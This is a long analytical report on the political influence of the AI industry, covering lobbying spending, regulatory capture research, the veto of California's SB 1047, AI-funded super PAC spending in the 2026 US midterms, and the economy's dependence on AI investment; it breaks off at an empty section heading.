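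Companies report their own lobbying costs to the EU register each year, including indirect costs such as events and commissioned papers, so the totals are only roughly comparable with American ones. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that want stricter lobbying rules, reported in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year to influence EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Meta was the biggest spender in the EU as well, at about €10 million.

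### Former officials and borrowed expertise

Lobbyists sell access, knowledge, or both. The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates, supplies both. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes two smaller firms that have risen in AI lobbying and fit this pattern. A retired Virginia congressman leads one, and a former Google antitrust lawyer who also handled the company's relations with Congress runs the other.

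Economists have tried to work out whether clients pay lobbyists for their knowledge or their connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue those lobbyists brought in fell by 24%. Their knowledge of legislation hadn't changed, so the lost revenue measures what clients had been paying for the connection to the senator. The remaining revenue may reflect knowledge, or connections to other people.

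Technical knowledge probably matters more in lobbying on AI than in lobbying on most other subjects. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a legislator who wants to know whether a testing requirement is technically possible will often have to ask a company that would be subject to it. The company can gain from this even if it answers truthfully, because it can describe the costs, which it knows in detail, and say little about the benefits, which it has no reason to study.

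Companies can also influence the research that officials would consult instead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews arguments that AI firms do this by controlling data and computing power, paying for academic research and sponsoring academic events, much as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once did. The parallel with tobacco is imperfect, because tobacco companies funded research to cast doubt on a harm they knew about, whereas a university group that takes computing credits from an AI laboratory may still publish results that embarrass it. The subtler risk is that funding affects which questions researchers study, and this is hard to detect because studies that nobody funds don't appear in the literature.

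### How researchers have looked for capture

Regulatory capture is hard to observe, and the three main attempts to study it in AI policy used different kinds of evidence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the channels of industry influence. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. These counts measure expert opinion, and experts may agree because they have observed the same thing or because they rely on the same sources.

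A 2026 paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, coded 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture in news coverage. Using news coverage ties the paper's claims to events, but journalists write about the conflicts they can see, so they report a company's public threat to leave a country and usually miss a private meeting where an official drops a clause. The instances are also attempts, so counting them doesn't show how many succeeded.

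Tran and colleagues examined the sources that interest groups cite to regulators. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and consider them. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies, then removed duplicates, mass campaigns and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments, checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand, and compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

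Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in their comments than other groups did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses did this no more than other groups did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that firms state their positions and leave the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

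The result weakens the version of the capture story in which industry wins by overwhelming officials with citations, but it doesn't rule out other versions. A developer can describe how its own model behaves without citing anyone, and an agency may be unable to get that information elsewhere. The sample covers only dockets to which the government responded, and in many of those the government asked for views without proposing a rule. The evidence also conflicts on whether comments change rules at all. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others, who found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love, who examined 854 federal rules and found that in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment led to no change in the binding text.

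### Does lobbying change outcomes?

NVIDIA's case shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Its lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But NVIDIA cut its lobbying from $940,000 to $620,000 in the second quarter, just before the administration first agreed in July to let some of those sales resume, and tripled its spending afterwards. Its chief executive also had direct access to the president, which lobbying reports do not cover. The case concerns trade rather than safety, but the same timing problem applies generally, because firms spend more when policy is about to change, whether or not they are causing the change.

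Some studies report very high returns on lobbying. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) examined a 2004 US law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies that had lobbied for the law saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The calculation attributes the entire saving to lobbying, which assumes the law would have failed without it. Companies that had not lobbied received the same tax break. The figure also comes from a successful campaign, so it excludes money spent lobbying for tax breaks that did not pass.

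Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) avoids the second difficulty by including proposals that failed. Kang estimated how spending for and against energy policies changed their chance of becoming law in the 2007–2008 Congress. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying was still above 130% because the policies were worth so much to the firms that even a slight change in probability was worth more than the lobbying cost.

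The best-known evidence on the other side is *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner and four co-authors (2009). They randomly selected 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed people on every side, and followed each issue for four years. Policy stayed the same on most of them. The side with more money, members or lobbyists was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, so the two sides' resources tend to balance. Another is that existing policy already reflects the past influence of powerful groups, which usually want to keep it.

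These findings conflict less than they seem to, because lobbying can be an excellent investment for a firm even if it is a poor predictor of who wins. In the earlier example, one large firm could pay $20 million to cut a testing rule's chance of passing by one percentage point and gain $30 million in expectation, a return of 50%. A researcher studying 98 issues could not detect that effect, because chance alone would shift the share of wins by about five points in either direction.

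How well Baumgartner's result carries over to AI depends on who opposes the companies. On copyright, AI firms face record labels, film studios and publishers, which have money and lobbyists of their own, so the balance he and his co-authors described probably holds. On safety testing, their opponents are mostly non-profit groups, some with wealthy donors, and no industry of comparable size loses money when a model goes untested.

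The advantage of existing policy applies more clearly to AI, and it can help either side. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) reported that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress considered a long ban on state AI regulation that the industry strongly backed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from a budget bill. The companies were seeking a change in policy and lost, though the Trump administration then moved against state laws by other routes. Safety advocates are usually the ones seeking change, but once a safety law exists, the industry has to seek change if it wants the law weakened or repealed.

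### Whose preferences become policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tested more broadly whether government follows ordinary voters at all. They assembled 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. When they used all three to predict adoption, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for middle-income citizens.

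Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, and critics questioned the statistics. The preferences of the middle and the affluent correlate at 0.78, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression. Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which the method greatly understated the influence of middle-income citizens even when the simulated government responded to them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found only 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way in 53% of them. Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities discards information about how far apart the groups were. They had also said in their original paper that average citizens often get the policies they want, because the affluent want them too.

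I think most readers of the exchange would agree that the critics weakened the claim about zero influence. They did less damage to the finding on interest groups, which is the one that concerns lobbying. In the model, the positions of business groups and mass-membership groups both predicted outcomes, with business groups the stronger predictor. But the interest-group score records which side groups took, not what they spent, and a group may back a proposal because it expects it to pass. The three predictors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

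The study's most useful finding for AI safety may be that changes favoured by about four-fifths of the public happened only 43% of the time. A very popular safety bill can therefore be more likely to fail than to pass, even before any AI company lobbies against it.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is the most often cited example of a victory for AI lobbying. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

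California's Senate passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Some academics objected that it would endanger open models, whose developers cannot control what others do with them, and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted amendments in August, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

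Company influence is easiest to trace in the bill's amendments. In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener to ask for particular changes. The August version dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic had asked, and Wiener publicly credited the company with several of the amendments. This is about as close to proof of influence as the subject allows, but it does not show whether the changes made the bill worse. Anthropic said after the changes that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

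No similar evidence links lobbying to the veto itself. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, this is an argument for regulating more companies, which no AI firm had lobbied for. A sceptic would answer that a governor who wants to please an industry needs a respectable reason for a veto, and that asking for a better bill still blocks the current one.

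Several explanations other than lobbying fit the same facts. Newsom's veto message opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor could worry about losing them even if no lobbyist had contacted him. Newsom had national ambitions, and senior figures in his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. He vetoed roughly one bill in six that year, so a veto was not unusual in itself. He also signed other AI bills that month, including one that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

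Companies that lobby in California report which bills they worked on and how much they spent in total, but not how much they spent on each bill. The cost of the campaign against SB 1047 is therefore unknown, and spending figures cannot settle what the campaign achieved. The bill's opponents failed to persuade a majority in either house, but they needed to persuade only Governor Newsom, because the legislature had not overridden a veto for more than four decades.

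It is fairly clear that lobbying changed the bill's text and that company opposition gave Newsom arguments and political cover for a veto. It is unknown whether he would have signed the bill if the companies had kept quiet. The vote counts are little help in settling this, because opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became milder. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no equivalent of the earlier bill's audits or shutdown requirement. If industry pressure mattered in both years, it seems to have affected how demanding the law was more than whether California passed one.

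## Election money and the 2026 US midterms

Lobbyists work on legislators who are already in office. Election money can change who holds office, and it can also frighten those who stay.

US law limits what a person may give directly to a federal candidate to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, and bars companies from giving to candidates. Neither rule applies to donations to super PACs, which is why they receive the largest sums. Super PACs must name their donors, but a type of nonprofit called a 501(c)(4) may do some campaigning without naming its donors publicly. Much of the AI money comes from individuals who grew rich from the industry, so little of it may appear in companies' own accounts.

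### The threat of spending

The AI networks copied their method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

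Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring a safety bill carries a 10% chance of an $8 million attack, and that the attack would cut the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the overall chance of re-election by two points, which may be enough to deter someone with only a mild interest in AI. If all 535 members of Congress reason this way, the super PAC influences all of them while paying to attack only a few.

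The super PAC's threat depends on what legislators believe, so it weakens if the candidates the super PAC opposes keep winning, even if the group has just as much money. The threat's effect is also very hard to measure, because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to sponsor.

The advertisements seldom try to change voters' minds about AI. One for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In the Illinois primaries, where candidates backed by AI and crypto money often lost, Fortune (2026) found that the advertisements only occasionally referred to either industry. Many voters therefore could not know who had paid for the advertisements unless an opponent told them.

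### The main networks

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. NOTUS reported that earlier donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The network supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through the super PAC American Mission. An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, backs Republicans.

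Public First wants binding rules for the most capable models. It too has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. The restriction may have limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's educational work can free other donations for campaigning.

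Two other groups campaign against AI money in elections. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and academics, and says it wants to make that money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together is led by Democratic strategists, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

Meta has concentrated its political spending on the states. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee, along with committees for Texas and Illinois. The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas. These sums are small compared with the cost of a US Senate campaign, but candidates for state legislatures usually have much less money.

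### What the published totals count

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million in independent expenditures, according to Gage. This is money spent for or against federal candidates without coordinating with them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two figures come from different trackers, which probably count different groups.

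A total of about $110 million is closer to the amount raised than the amount spent. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reported in mid-August that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races. The largest figure, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and combines the two industries. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of it, which leaves about $80 million, close to the $79 million that Stan reports for AI.

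Of Gage's $72.3 million in federal races, groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. These figures leave out Meta's state committees and anything that nonprofits spent on issue advertising. They may also miss some of Leading the Future's money. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

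### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI took place in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where the incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to take the seat.

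Leading the Future made Bores its first big target. In an early advertisement, it warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By March the network had spent $1.95 million against him, and a group supporting him had spent about $600,000. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* published a poll from that month supplied by Public First Action, which wanted Bores to win. The poll put him at 20%, one point ahead of his fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson.

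Spending then rose on both sides. Leading the Future spent a total of about $8 million against Bores, while Public First and other groups that favour safety rules spent $19 million supporting him. Michael Bloomberg, the former New York City mayor, contributed $10 million to help Lasher. On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a safety law, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored it. The group did not publicly celebrate his win, and he told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them.

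Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports safety rules, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. The timing partly supports this, since a poll already had Bores at 20% when spending against him was still three times the spending for him. But an ally commissioned that poll, and a candidate can rise in a crowded race through ordinary campaigning. After March, spending for Bores exceeded spending against him by so much that the final result doesn't show the separate effect of each.

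Legislators elsewhere could take the race as a reason to avoid sponsoring safety laws or as a reason to sponsor them. Bores wrote a safety law, faced an $8 million attack and lost, but he also became nationally known and attracted $19 million in support, which an obscure state legislator could hardly have expected otherwise. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of attack might no longer deter a sponsor who expected support from a rival network.

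The same night, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his state Senate election after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He had made AI super PAC money one of his campaign themes.

### Safe seats and competitive races

A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that all three candidates backed by Leading the Future in the March primaries in Texas and North Carolina won. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that the two Texas candidates avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote, which suggests their races were never close. Its network had spent nearly $750,000 on Gober alone.

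Spending in a safe district may still benefit an industry, because a new member of Congress may be grateful for early support and remain an ally for decades. But a win in a safe seat provides almost no evidence about whether the money changed votes.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and ended with over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount spent in such a race went to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million on her behalf, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

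The table lists the general-election candidates whom Gage and White name, sorted by party and backer. Some of them received the money only in their primaries, and the list is incomplete.

| Backer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | – | Lost: Collins (Maine), Rogers (Michigan), Hinson (Iowa), Marshall (Kansas) |
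| Public First | Won: Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania), Wiener (California) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |

All five Democrats won and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. The candidate's party predicts the result far better than the donor's view of AI does. In Florida's 25th District, Democrat Jared Moskowitz won with Leading the Future's support against a Republican whom Public First had backed. Gage says that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, but that record excludes Moskowitz's win.

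The two groups that campaign against AI money had the best win record. Gage credits them with 11 defeats out of 11 targets. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, appears on both groups' lists, so the 11 defeats cover ten people, nine of them Republicans. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans would have had an excellent record even if its advertisements had no effect. Gage also warns about the difficulty of separating the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

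White's headline result, that crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, should be read with similar care. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. However, crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing total in Ohio. The AI spending that White lists for the nine losses totals only about $7 million, and nearly $1 million of that came from Public First, which wants more regulation.

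### Fairshake in 2024 and 2026

The crypto industry is the best available comparison because it has used the same strategy in two elections. It raised over $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent at least $133 million on federal races, The Intercept (2024) reported. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* shows that over $40 million went to Ohio, where the Republican Bernie Moreno defeated Senator Sherrod Brown, a prominent critic of crypto. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, took credit for the result. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The next Congress passed a law that the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to the dollar.

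Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won, even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. That was more than the industry had spent against him in his earlier Ohio Senate race, which he lost.

In 2024, Brown lost by less than four points while Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11, so Brown ran well ahead of his party despite the money spent against him. By 2026, the national mood had shifted towards the Democrats. The money probably mattered less in both elections than Fairshake claimed after the first and its critics claimed after the second.

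Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races in 2026, about the same rate as the 91% it claimed for 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost.

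Fairshake also had more to lose in a good year for Democrats than a bipartisan group might. It and its two affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, and $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Its one large success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn, who lost to the Republican Pete Ricketts.

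Crypto money did better in primaries. Almost two-thirds of the $48.5 million that the industry spent in competitive primaries and run-offs backed winners ($30.8 million). This fits the findings of *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), which combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections, because most voters already know which party they prefer. The effects were larger in some primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. An AI company that wants to change who sits in Congress should therefore get more for its money from an open primary in a safe district than from a close contest in November.

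Fairshake's influence over legislation had limits even before it lost in Ohio. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill, in September 2026 because Democrats opposed it. Those Democrats had already seen Brown lose in 2024. White argues that much of Fairshake's power rests on legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

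### Did the money backfire?

Some campaigners say Big Tech's election spending backfired, including in the In These Times article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. To backfire, the money must have left the candidate it was meant to help worse off than if nobody had spent it. A well-funded candidate's loss shows only that the money wasn't enough to win.

Senate upsets did not require an AI super PAC in the race. Graham's defeat looks like a backfire because Andrews attacked him over the AI industry's support, but Republicans also lost seats in Kansas, where AI groups spent just $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists only crypto money.

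Other wealthy donors did badly too. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $446 million and that his candidates won one of the 21 races he paid into. The billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, according to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026). Anger at rich donors in general, or the fact that most of this money backed Republicans, might explain these results without any reaction against AI in particular.

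How super PACs choose races biases the evidence on whether their spending works. Spending looks effective when it goes to safe candidates and harmful when it goes to allies in trouble, who were already likely to lose. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Graham as an ally in trouble, supported by an industry worried about losing friends in a hostile political climate.

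Kovacevich gives the industry's interpretation in Landymore (2026), *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*. He says the result was an anti-Trump wave, not an anti-technology mandate, and that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centres won more often than those who supported them. The first point is consistent with the party pattern in the table. The second has the same weakness as the backfire claim, since candidates who opposed bans may have been running in states that were easier for Democrats to win. The local ballot measures on data centres are also evidence against his argument, because voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 and no candidate's party was on the ballot.

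There is better evidence that the spending made AI more visible. Bores said that the attacks on him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Greater visibility could matter more for regulation than lost votes if it lasts. In June, a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39.

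### Separating the money from the national swing

One approach would be to compare candidates of the same party in similar districts:

effect of AI money ≈ swing in funded races − swing in similar unfunded races

If Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost nine points compared with 2024, and similar Republicans without that backing lost eight, the money might account for one point of the loss and the national swing for the rest. The two groups would need to have polled similarly before the money arrived. Otherwise, the estimate would include the effect of the troubles that attracted the super PACs.

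Television markets offer a cleaner test, because their borders often divide similar neighbouring counties. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used these borders to study presidential elections and found that an advertising advantage increased a candidate's share of the vote. The same method could show whether Graham did better or worse where voters saw more of the advertisements supporting her. To isolate a reaction against the donors, researchers could show voters the same candidate and tell only some of them, chosen at random, that AI investors had paid for the campaign.

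None of these tests would measure the effect on legislators who were never attacked. To measure that, researchers would need to check whether members who served both before and after the election became more willing to sponsor safety bills. Counting all the safety bills in the new Congress would mostly measure the change of majority. Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and is looking towards 2028, so members deciding whether to sponsor a bill in 2027 will still have to guess how much it could hurt them with its remaining $20 million.

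## The economy's dependence on AI investment

An industry can keep its influence even when the candidates it backs lose elections. If officials believe that a rule would make companies invest less, they may drop it even though nobody has lobbied or paid them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that governments in market economies leave most decisions about jobs and production to private business. They can forbid a company to do something, but they can't usually order it to build a factory, so they have to make building attractive. Voters blame governments for unemployment, so officials treat the needs of business as a public concern rather than as one more interest group's request.

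In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom explained why businesses can deter regulation without making threats. A company facing a costly new rule may cancel a project because it would no longer be profitable. Jobs disappear and the government suffers, although nobody meant to punish it. Officials who expect this avoid such rules. This influence is as hard to measure as the threat of super PAC spending, but Newsom's reference to California's many leading AI companies in his veto of SB 1047 is a rare visible sign of it.

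### From investment to a fear of recession

Applied to AI, the argument is that if investors expected a rule to reduce profits, companies would build fewer data centres and order fewer chips. Growth would slow and share prices would fall. People with shares or retirement accounts would feel poorer and spend less, and public pension funds might need more money from taxpayers. Tax receipts would fall just as demands on the budget rose, and the government would approach the next election in a downturn.

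Whether a safety rule reduces AI investment depends on how much it costs developers. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that testing and incident reporting cost five developers $100 million each per year. The total would be about 0.06% of that spending, too little to change many investment plans. A cap on computing power or a long wait before each release could change them a great deal. The structural power that the industry gets from the economy's dependence on its investment should therefore protect it best against the strictest rules.

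### How much of the economy depends on AI

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the US buildout will require investment averaging about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway or telecommunications booms took. US business investment is normally around 14% of GDP, so AI would account for roughly a quarter of it. The five companies' capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, so lenders and property investors would also lose from a slowdown.

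AI's contribution to growth is smaller than its share of investment suggests. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to AI investment. The high estimate of AI's share of growth is one third, from PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). But GDP measures only domestic production, so when a US company buys an imported chip, the investment adds to GDP and the import subtracts the same amount. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI investment and the related imports were about equal in the third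 quarter.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. The buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. With the rise in share prices included, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In the model, a reversal of both would do roughly the same amount of damage, but faster. This would be a much smaller setback than the recession of 2007–09, when the US economy shrank by about 4%. Furman's estimate comes from one model and leaves out any gains in productivity, but it suggests that governments have at least as much reason to worry about a fall in share prices as about a halt in construction.

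In October 2025, JPMorgan analysts counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. That figure includes each company's full value, even the part from products like search engines and office software, so it is closer to an upper bound on AI's share of the index.

Slower AI investment would also help some people. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the first estimate that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell by 3.3% as data centres displaced home building. Furman adds that the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so extra demand from AI leads to higher interest rates. If AI spending fell, the Federal Reserve could lower rates and revive some of the building that high rates had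 prevented.

Officials may pay more attention to the headline number than to these corrections. Five days before the midterms, on his way to a rally in South Carolina, President Trump cited the 3.4% figure and told reporters the country was "doing unbelievably well". His party then lost both houses of Congress, including the Senate race in South Carolina. If fast growth doesn't protect a government from voters angry about prices, its leaders have less reason to put growth ahead of everything else.

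### California's tax base

California's budget depends on AI more directly. Personal income tax provides more than half of the state's general revenue, and the top 1% of earners usually pay 40% to 50% of that tax. Much of their income comes from shares. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated that share-based pay at a handful of large technology companies accounted for roughly a tenth of the income tax withheld from Californians' pay in 2024. In November 2025, the office warned that enthusiasm for AI was lifting tax receipts and that the stock market looked overheated. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the state's income tax receipts fell by about a quarter in one year.

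Even a governor in this position who thinks a safety rule is right has a reason to avoid frightening investors. Fear of losing the tax base may also have hurt Proposition 40, a 2026 ballot measure for a 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that the measure was heading for defeat in early returns and that Newsom had opposed it. Technology leaders also paid for a large campaign against it, so the result doesn't show how much that fear mattered.

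### Defence and competition with China

Governments also depend on AI companies for technology that they couldn't quickly replace just by spending money. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want the best models, and only a few companies make them. Officials who believe that the United States is in a race with China may also think that any rule that slows American developers helps China. Companies can use both concerns to argue against regulation without mentioning jobs or taxes.

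The race argument protects the industry as a whole better than it protects any one company, since the Pentagon can switch suppliers if several are nearly as good. It also supports some kinds of regulation. Governments restrict chip exports because they think the technology matters for security. In early December 2026, senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of the company's chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The same reasoning supports rules to stop the theft of models or to test whether they help people build weapons, but it is harder to reconcile with a rule that delays every release.

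The US government has overridden this kind of dependence before. In 1981 the Defense Department urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T, because the military relied on the company's telephone network. The Justice Department continued the case, and AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. The settlement kept a central point of contact for national security, so the government met the military's need while still breaking up the company.

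### The share fall after the midterms

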